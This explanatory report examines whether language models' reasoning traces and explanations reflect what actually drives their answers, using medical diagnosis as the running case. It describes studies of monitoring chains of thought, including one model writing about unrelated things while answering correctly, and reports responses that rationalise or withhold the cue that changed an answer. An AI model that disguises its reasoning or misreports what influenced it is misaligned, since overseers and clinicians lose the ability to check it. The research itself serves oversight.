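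Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise that concern and a more basic one. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" could mean either. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also argue that accuracy alone could never show that a model monitors itself, since a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would detect injections without any self-monitoring.

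In an earlier kind of experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes combining safeguards against such shortcuts, including sham injections, random disturbances with the same impact, and an observer that sees only the model's visible output. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks models which position in a text researchers altered and scores only the first token of the reply, so that a model can't work out the answer from what it has already written.

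Even if some of the successes are real introspection, they would show only that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state. The reply to "why dissection?" needn't be a reconstruction from the answer, but it might still not draw on whatever decided the diagnosis. An injected concept is strong and out of place, and the model is told to look for it. Taking account of a triage note is normal processing, so a model that can detect anomalies might not notice the note's influence. The doctor also needs to know what influenced the answer, and the open-weight models usually got that part wrong. If the chatbot denied that the note influenced it, that would be only weak evidence that the note had no influence, since Opus 4.1 failed in about four out of five trials under the best conditions.

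### Detecting unfaithful traces from circuits

A developer could use software to compare a model's reasoning with its internal computation, instead of relying on the model's self-knowledge. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this for individual traces. In each sentence, the detector picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small attribution graph for those tokens, which gives an internal description of the sentence. It gets a second description by averaging the model's activations over the sentence's words. It then compares the two descriptions across the whole trace and classifies the trace as unfaithful if they differ by more than a set amount.

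The researchers tested it on traces from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using four sets of questions. The table compares its accuracy with that of a language model that judged the traces by reading them.

| Questions | Circuit-based detector | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biomedicine | 78.0% | 70.2% |

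Human annotators labelled the traces used to train and test the detector. They applied set criteria to visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seem to rationalise an answer already chosen. The detector matched their judgements in roughly three cases out of four, but those judgements may be wrong about what happened inside the model. If Jacovi and Goldberg are correct, people can't reliably tell this from reading a trace. The detector may therefore have partly learned which traces look suspicious to people. A better test would use traces with a known cause, such as a planted cue.

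The detector also transfers poorly between some subjects. When it was trained on algebra and tested on another subject, or the reverse, it mostly scored less than half as high as a detector trained on the subject being tested. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

### Why internal evidence needs its own checks

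A measurement of activations can look convincing and still be unrelated to the information a researcher cares about. For instance, the probes that predicted R1's answer before it had written anything show that the activations contained the answer, but not that the model used it when writing its reasons.

One experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* took a model's activations from the moment it answered and inserted them in place of those it had while explaining the answer. This shifted its predictions for the next word by 0.194 on the paper's scale. As a control, activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option were inserted instead, and they shifted the predictions by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from replacing the activations, whatever the new ones contained. Without the control, the first result might have suggested that the explanation draws on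 the decision.

Another experiment looked for the pattern in the activations that represents the expert's choice. In Llama 3.2 3B, the pattern accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on new questions. Erasing it changed the explanation more than erasing a random pattern of typical shape did. A control repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so the resulting pattern couldn't represent the expert's choice. Erasing that pattern still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Even the original pattern's effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

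A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one version of this test. However, the change to the expert's choice was about three times as large as the change in one control and twelve times as large as in the other, so its size alone might explain the result. The paper rightly leaves this question open, especially since the experiments altered only one pattern at one point in the text. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, and the model could have used it again while generating its explanation.

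Similar caution applies to attribution graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature, they hold some of the model's other activations fixed, which guarantees some effects that the graph predicts. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

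## How much of a model's reasoning can users read?

The bus driver's doctor can't inspect a commercial chatbot's activations, and she usually can't read its reasoning trace either. Her hospital's software sends requests to the provider's computers through an interface called an API, and she sees at most what the provider returns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace.

| Model | What the API returns by default | What a developer can ask for |
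|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Visible response | Summary of the trace |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Visible response | Summary of the trace, by a different model |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series (Google) | Visible response | Summary of the trace |
| GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | Full trace and visible response, if the hospital runs the model itself | Nothing more to ask for |

The entries for the closed models come from the companies' current developer guides: OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google's guide doesn't cover Gemini 4.

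Anthropic has narrowed access to its models' reasoning over time. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, developers got a summary unless they turned it off, and its first few lines were more detailed than the rest. With the newest models, they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic also sends the hospital the full trace in encrypted form, so that the hospital's software can return it with the next message and the model can continue its reasoning. The hospital pays for every token of the trace but can't read it. If the doctor asks Fable 5.2 to copy its reasoning into the response, the model may refuse.

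Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning trace directly. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer on OpenAI's forum points out that GPT-OSS gives full access to its reasoning, unlike OpenAI's closed models. *What is reasoning* explains that GPT-OSS has learned to put its rough work in a separate "analysis" channel. Whoever runs the software decides whether to show that channel to users.

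### Why companies withhold the trace

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces with its o1 models in 2024. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interprets as a wish to stop other companies from training on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it is still a main concern. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, so Anthropic now checks that nobody has changed the conversation. Anthropic also argues that a model trained on stolen reasoning can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks.

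Hidden reasoning makes work harder for people who have to check answers. Willison, who builds software on language models, calls it a big step backwards that he can run a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model evaluated it. Summaries don't fully make up for this. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who requested summaries reports getting them for roughly half of GPT-5's replies, while many others were blank. Another participant wants users to see the sources and steps behind an answer so that they can trust it. Some blanks are deliberate. According to Google's *Gemini の思考*, a more recent guide in Japanese, a summary may be empty because the model did too little reasoning to summarise.

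Even professional evaluators can't always read a model's reasoning traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes three days of outside testing by Apollo Research, which could read Astra's traces on two of those days. Apollo had no access to the traces of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra identified a situation as a possible test.

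Distillation is a good reason not to hand out traces in bulk, but a weaker reason to stop a hospital from reading the one trace behind a disputed diagnosis. A provider that made exceptions would still have to tell hospitals from distillers posing as hospitals. OpenAI already requires some organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models. It doesn't offer verified customers the traces themselves, though it could do so on the same basis.

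### What disappears on the way to the user

Even the raw trace may not mention the triage note that changed the diagnosis. If it does, a summary can still drop the mention.

Suppose the bus driver's trace runs to forty lines, and one of them is a remark that the triage nurse suspected a heart attack, so the model will start there. A summary could cover every medical argument in the trace and omit that remark. It would still preserve the key ideas, as Anthropic says its summaries do, but a reader who wants to know what influenced the answer may need the remark that the summariser treated as minor. If traces mentioned the nurse's note 70% of the time and summaries kept half of those mentions, the doctor would see a mention in only 35% of cases. The model that writes the summary can also make mistakes, and the doctor can't check the summary against the original trace.

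Readers can also easily mistake summaries for traces. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for the capital of France and gets a first-person summary whose narrator considers adding a hint of the city's charm to the answer. Even a full trace may not show how a model reached its answer, so Google promises too much when it advises developers to read summaries to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion".

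A user who sees only the visible response loses more still. Young found that responses mentioned planted cues far less often than traces did, but a response can also contradict the trace. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* tests for this in eight open-weight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems, harmful requests and questions about opinions. They then repeated each question with a cue or in a different setting, for example by telling the model that it was serving a paying customer. When the answer changed, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked the output for three faults:

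- **Self-disagreement:** the trace reaches one answer and the response gives another.
- **Post-hoc rationalisation:** the answers match, but the explanation in the response misrepresents how the trace got there.
- **Withholding:** neither the trace nor the response mentions the cue or setting that changed the answer.

The two smallest models gave responses that conflicted with their own traces in more than 30% of these cases. Rationalisation appeared in every model. In one example, the trace showed that the model's result wasn't among the options and raised the possibility of a typo in the question or a miscalculation. The response left out this doubt and presented option A as correct.

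These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers looked only at cases where the answer had already changed. The judge may also have overcounted rationalisation, because the researchers first told it about a model that guesses and then covers up the guess, and then asked whether this response was consistent. The paper calls all three faults "scheming", but a tiny model that works out 70 and then answers 777 has more likely lost track of its calculation. The example with the missing option is more worrying, because a reader of the response would have no reason to doubt the answer.

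The researchers also told models to finish within a set number of tokens. The trace then shrank from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's output and from 83% to 37% of Qwen3-4B's, and withholding became more common. Because tokens cost money, developers have a reason to ask for shorter reasoning.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its reasoning in its activations, without writing it down. A standard model runs through its layers once for each token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, can do more of this unwritten reasoning. Before it writes the next token, it sends the output of a group of layers back through the same group, perhaps several times, and each pass can advance the reasoning.

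At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, writes that the method is attractive because looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also reports that safety researchers were alarmed, and that several worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

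Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that he didn't deny the use of recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't say how many loops Astra runs, and the post's estimate of three or four is a guess based on his statement. TNW (2026) mentions further reports, which OpenAI hadn't confirmed, that the company had deliberately limited what people could see of the model's outputs to improve its abilities.

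Astra, a looped model, writes reasoning traces, and OpenAI has published examples. Some coverage made it sound more opaque than it is. Kahn, for example, writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. The number that matters to a reader is how many steps of computation happen in a row between one written token and the next, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure it. A 32-layer model that runs through its layers twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs through them once, and its trace needn't be any harder to follow.

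Doubling the number of layers could still matter. The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author isn't very confident in the estimate and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the post, is also concerned that OpenAI may have a "dial" that it could easily turn up later. Huginn, a research model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could then run with 64. However, the largest looped model in the published research uses only two loops, which suggests that using many may not be worth the extra computation.

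### How OpenAI measures what a trace reveals

OpenAI's system card gives better evidence about Astra's traces than the argument over the model's design. Rather than try to score faithfulness directly, the company builds on the tests in its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), in which a second model, the monitor, tries to work out from the trace what the first one did. In some tests, the monitor has to decide whether a cue influenced the answer. In others, it has to work out which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

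Astra's traces scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter traces that leave out the evidence, including more that are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote longer traces, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Its visible responses mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A trace therefore doesn't always reveal more than the response about what influenced an answer, although monitors that could read traces still did much better overall than those that saw only actions and responses. Those monitors read the raw traces, so a customer who sees only a summary should expect to do worse.

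OpenAI also measures how well a model can control the form of its trace. In its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, researchers gave 13 models instructions about their traces, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning. But Astra has since followed such instructions in 60.9% of its traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In traces of that length, GPT-5.5 had complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

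In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, yet it answered correctly. That question takes only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

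OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its traces increased. Training that rewards or penalises what a trace contains can make the trace less informative, because the model may learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase in control, but that doesn't settle whether looping helped Astra do more without writing.

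Pachocki has since written, in an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading traces is "progressively diminishing". The company is looking into monitoring activations instead, and into training that encourages informative traces without teaching models to disguise their reasoning. It has said it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't published, unless it has new ways to show that a model is behaving as intended.

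## What can changing the details of a case reveal about an answer?

The bus driver's hospital can't read the chatbot's reasoning trace, but it can test the chatbot on other cases. If the staff delete the triage note and the diagnosis changes from heart attack to aortic dissection, they have evidence that the first answer depended on the note, without relying on the model's own account. This is called case-based probing: giving a model chosen or altered cases and comparing its answers to infer what they depend on. The cue test is a form of case-based probing in which the altered detail is a planted suggestion.

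A careful probe has five steps:

1. Fix a case, including the wording of the question and any answer options.
2. Choose one detail and write down whether it should affect the answer.
3. Make a counterfactual case, a copy in which only that detail differs.
4. Put both versions to the model many times, each time in a new conversation.
5. Compare how often each answer occurs, and compare the reasons the model gives.

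The expectation in the second step comes from medical knowledge. If the bus driver's blood pressure were the same in both arms, a dissection would be less likely, so the model should at least become less sure of it. If he drove a taxi instead of a bus, nothing should change. A model can fail by ignoring a detail that matters or by responding to one that doesn't. Researchers need to write down the expectation before they see the result, because a doctor can find a medical explanation for almost any result.

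### How many runs a comparison needs

A model can answer the same case differently from one run to the next. Suppose the chatbot answers "dissection" in 90% of runs without the triage note and 60% with it, and "heart attack" in the rest. The note has a large effect, but a researcher who runs each version once will get matching diagnoses 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and may conclude that the note does nothing. Another 6% of the time, she will see a change in the wrong direction.

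Comparing one run of each version can also suggest an effect that isn't there. If the model answered "dissection" in 70% of runs of both versions, the two answers would still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

With 50 runs of each version, the researcher should see about 45 dissections without the note and 30 with it. That 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so she could be confident that the note matters but not sure how much. Because she changed nothing else, she could also say that the note caused the difference, at least for this model and case.

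In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's explanations can omit something that affects its answers. They asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the two genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same. GPT-3.5 now preferred the 54-year-old, who had become the woman, 70% of the time, although it would still have preferred the 26-year-old if it had been judging by those qualities. Its explanations for both versions often cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

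For their main experiments, they collected 50 responses to each version of a case and gave every detail two scores. The first measures how far the answers shift when the detail changes:

effect = sum over answers of P(answer | changed case) × ln [P(answer | changed case) ÷ P(answer | original case)]

An effect of zero means the answers didn't shift. Deleting the triage note in the example above, which raises "dissection" from 60% to 90%, gives 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23. The second score is the share of explanations that present the detail as a reason. If the explanations are faithful, details with large effects should appear in them often and details with small effects rarely.

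One exam case describes a 19-year-old woman with an eating disorder who collapses at cheerleading practice and then refuses treatment. The question is how to manage her condition in the long term. The detail that most influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was that she was alert and oriented when she reached the hospital, which had an effect of 0.32. None of its explanations mentioned this detail, but all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A mismatch like this is more useful to a hospital than a general faithfulness score because it shows what the explanations leave out.

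### When either of two findings is enough

A detail can show almost no effect in this test and still have contributed to the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tests models by deleting the findings they cite, and one of its exam cases shows how this can happen. A 6-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large vacuoles (bubble-like compartments) with microbes inside. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that affects both pigment and immune cells. In this example, the model cites the infections, the boy's colouring and the vacuoles as its reasons.

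If a researcher deletes the silver hair and the model still answers "Chediak-Higashi" every time, the hair may still have played a part in the original answer, and the model may have been right to cite it. A doctor who had relied on the hair would give the same answer without it, because the edited case also mentions the pale skin and the vacuoles. *Lysosomal Vesicles, Giant Granules, and Erythrophagocytosis in Chédiak-Higashi Syndrome* (Beken, Ünal and Gümrük, 2014) describes giant inclusions in blood cells as the most reliable clinical sign of the disease.

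The researcher can learn more by deleting combinations of findings. In the table, the skin and hair count as one finding because both reflect the same lack of pigment. The numbers are invented.

| Pale skin and silver hair | Vacuoles | "Chediak-Higashi" in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the case | In the case | 49 |
| Deleted | In the case | 48 |
| In the case | Deleted | 47 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 12 |

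Deleting the colouring alone loses one diagnosis, deleting the vacuoles alone loses two, and deleting both loses 37. Each finding makes up for the absence of the other, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have decided that neither mattered. SHAP deals with this by averaging each finding's effect over combinations. Adding the colouring raises the rate by 70 percentage points when the vacuoles are absent and by 2 when they are present, for an average of 36. The same calculation gives 38 for the vacuoles.

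The infections are redundant simply because the case mentions them twice. In the altered copy that Afolabi and colleagues print, a marker replaces the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that bacterial infections have put the boy in hospital several times. If the model gave the same diagnosis for this copy, that would not show whether the infections mattered.

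The number of runs needed to test every combination of details grows quickly. Matton and colleagues identified about ten separate details in a typical medical exam case. Ten details have 1,024 combinations, which would take 51,200 runs at 50 runs each. Researchers therefore have to use medical knowledge to pick out findings that could substitute for one another and delete those together.

They can also make the case harder by adding Griscelli syndrome type 2 as an option. None of the other options in the exam question explains silver hair, so the colouring is enough to pick the right one. Griscelli syndrome type 2 would be harder to rule out. According to *Congenital neutropenia*, a review of related blood disorders, it involves albinism and immune deficiency, like Chediak-Higashi syndrome, but lacks the giant granules in blood cells. The choice is realistic, since Naseri and Shukla (2026),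 in *A look inside Chediak-Higashi syndrome*, describe a 3-year-old with silvery hair and repeated infections whose doctors considered Griscelli syndrome among other diagnoses.

If the researcher added Griscelli syndrome to the options, the answer should depend on the blood cells. She could then replace the vacuoles with a normal result and see whether the model changed its answer. Replacing them is a stronger test than deleting them, because a normal result counts against Chediak-Higashi, whereas omitting the result only leaves it unknown.

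Even testing every combination of details doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. One model might weigh the colouring and the vacuoles together in every case. Another might check the blood result first and consider the colouring only if that result is missing. Both could produce the numbers in the table, although the silver hair played no part in the second model's original diagnosis. To tell them apart, a researcher would need evidence from inside the model, such as experiments on its activations.

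### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

A model might also reach "Chediak-Higashi" because those words often follow "silver hair" in exam material. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of shortcut by changing the answer options but not the patient's details. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions that includes the infant's case, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. They reasoned that a model that works through the medicine should notice that the original answer is missing and choose the new option.

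| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The drops are large enough to show that the answers depended heavily on which options were listed, but pattern matching can't be the whole explanation. A model that could only look for a familiar answer would have found none and would almost never have chosen the new option, but Llama chose it on 29 of the 68 questions and R1 on 57.

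The altered questions also set a different task, because a model has to decide that every remaining option is wrong rather than just pick the best one. This is harder when a question asks for the most appropriate next step and several steps would be acceptable. The researchers had to drop 32 of their 100 questions, which suggests that removing the best answer often leaves another that a doctor could defend. In the example they print, the missing answer is "Reassurance". A model that then picks an unnecessary test may have understood the patient and chosen what looked like the least bad option.

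Alternatively, the models may have learned from exams that "none of the other answers" is seldom right. That would also be pattern matching, but about exams rather than diseases, and it would matter much less in a hospital, where nobody gives the chatbot a list of options.

Two more tests would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could replace a wrong option with the new phrase to see whether its presence alone disrupts the models. They could also ask the questions without any options. If a model then suggested reassurance, but wouldn't choose "none of the other answers" when given options, the fault would lie in how it handles the format. Bedi and colleagues don't report either test, or how doctors would score on the altered questions.

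The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* points out that the models may be able to reason, but not reliably. The two models trained to reason lost the least accuracy, which fits that view. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Changing who the patient is

A hospital can check whether its chatbot treats women with chest pain differently by keeping the symptoms the same and changing the patient's sex. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) ran a similar test on six models, using 150 MedQA questions. It added a sentence before each question that described the patient as a man or a woman and as white, black or Hispanic, then compared each model's answers with its answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons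 (20.3%).

This figure is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the answers changed when the question stayed the same, and the models ran at a setting that makes their output partly random. If a model gave its usual answer nine times in ten, two runs of an identical question would differ about 18% of the time, which would account for almost the whole effect. The study's figures are also inconsistent. Its rates for individual models range from 16.0% for Google's MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, a small medical model, and average 36%. Every model faced the same number of comparisons, so that average should equal the overall rate of 20.3%. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

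The added sentences also changed more than race and sex. The software set the patient's age to 45 unless it detected an age at the start of the question. One case therefore introduced a white man of 45 and described a woman of 25 in the same sentence. MedGemma's answer to this question changed for four of the six descriptions. Its original reasoning had treated the patient as a young adult, so the new age might explain the change. But its answer stayed the same for the black man and the Hispanic man, who were also 45, so chance may also have played a part. An automated judge labelled two of the changed explanations as evidence of stereotyping, but no clinician checked these labels. Purkayastha and colleagues accept that their results don't isolate the effect of race or sex.

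Comparing the six descriptions with one another would be better. All six contain the same clumsy sentence, so a consistent difference between black and white patients of the same sex would be much harder to attribute to the wording.

The study's other test asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct, much as Mayne and colleagues had done with heart disease and house prices. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, MedGemma raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. GPT-4o mini failed in another case when it changed a young man with bowel disease to a young woman and its answer stayed the same. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and there may have been no small change that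 would make that option correct.

The strongest evidence that a patient's background can change a model's medical recommendations comes from *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's social or demographic description but keeping the clinical facts the same. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

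The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the case described the patient as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income ones. All nine models showed these patterns. Random variation would push answers in every direction, so it can't explain a consistent difference across so many cases.

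The review reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences the study found, though some could still have a medical basis. Homelessness, for example, can affect a patient's risk of infection and chances of getting follow-up care, so a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer. A model may also treat a label, such as a patient's sexuality, as relevant simply because the case mentions it, even when nothing depends on it. Researchers can check for this by comparing labelled patients with one another as well as with an unlabelled one.

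In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using the same number of labels and an unlabelled version of each case. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed to do worse on several measures. So a more capable model isn't necessarily less sensitive to who the patient is.

As with the loan applications, these averages don't show which individuals were affected. If one patient complained, the hospital would need to rerun her case many times with and without the label.

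### When an edit creates a different case

All these comparisons assume that the researcher changed the detail she meant to change and nothing else. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their counterfactual cases and found that it generally did this well but made several kinds of error. When it removed a patient's gender, it left "he" and "his" in the text. When it removed another patient's vital signs, it also deleted his body mass index. In a third case, it removed an ultrasound result showing a mass near the ovary, but the question still asked what kind of cell "this adnexal mass" came from.

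The first kind of error can hide an effect, because the model can still recover the missing detail, and the second can create a false effect. The third makes the case nonsensical, so the answer reveals little about how the model treats real patients.

A model may answer as usual even when a changed detail makes the case nonsensical. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of clinical trials and asked what the trials showed about a treatment. They replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a poison. The models mostly gave the same answers as before. Even with instructions to be sceptical, no model answered "uncertain" much more often than it had for the real treatments. The average increases were below 13 percentage points. The models were partly following instructions, since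 the question was about what the supplied trials showed.

Some reasoning traces reveal a problem for probe design, which is that the model can reinterpret an altered case and answer its own version instead. In one trial report, the treatment had been changed to a SIM card, and the model interpreted this as something that might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. A researcher who compared this answer with the original would think she was measuring the effect of her edit, when she was in effect measuring the model's. This is a good reason to read the traces of altered cases where they are available, and to have a clinician check that each altered patient could exist.

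Even a clean edit to a realistic case supports conclusions only about similar cases. Suppose the hospital changes the bus driver to a woman, and the chatbot answers "dissection" in all 50 runs of both versions. The driver's symptoms are so typical of dissection that the patient's sex could hardly have changed the diagnosis. In a patient with milder pain and a smaller difference between the arms, the same model might give sex enough weight to change the answer. To find out, the hospital would have to test borderline patients, for whom the chatbot's answers already vary from run to run.

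## What have tests of medical explanations found?

Several teams have altered medical exam questions and compared the effect on models' answers with the reasons the models gave. Most conclude that the reasons are largely unfaithful. The evidence for this is good when someone has told the model what to answer, but much weaker when the model is explaining a diagnosis it drew from the patient's findings.

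### Does the answer depend on the findings the model cites?

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and every step had to include a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. Removing a quotation changed the answer 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model.

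Afolabi and colleagues removed evidence from the question and had the model write fresh reasoning about what remained. They call this removing a reasoning step, and conclude that the steps often don't drive the answers. To test the steps themselves, they would have had to edit them, as Lanham and colleagues did. Their experiment shows how often the answer depends on one particular piece of the cited evidence. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that a single removal can't show whether a step is unnecessary or redundant, as a step citing the infant's silver hair might be. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound.

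They also report that removals improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The claim compares two rates. The damage rate is the share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model had first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the share that made the answer right, among questions it had first got wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
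|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first answered correctly | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Questions first answered wrongly | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

The rescue rates are higher, but they cover only 8 to 14 questions per model. For ChatGPT-5, the average removal spoiled about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and rescued about 2.5 (31% of 8). The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 rescued for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini. So removals did more harm than good, which is why accuracy fell for all three models. (The main text puts Claude's fall at 1 percentage point, but the appendix figures give 8, which is also what the two rates imply.)

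Some of the rescues may also be due to ordinary variation between runs. The researchers didn't report rerunning the unedited questions, so it's unclear how many.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the key concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then removed each concept from the question in turn. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The answer changed less often when it was originally right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), which the researchers call a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then make up medical reasons for them.

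A simpler explanation is that the models' answers to some questions were already unstable. Removals changed the answer most often on questions where a model already gave different answers to the unedited version. On the questions MedGemma answered least consistently, 90% of removals changed its answer. In the study's worked example, GPT-4o mini changed its answer after the removal of "DiGeorge syndrome", although the printed case never mentions it. If there was nothing to remove, the change was most likely due to chance.

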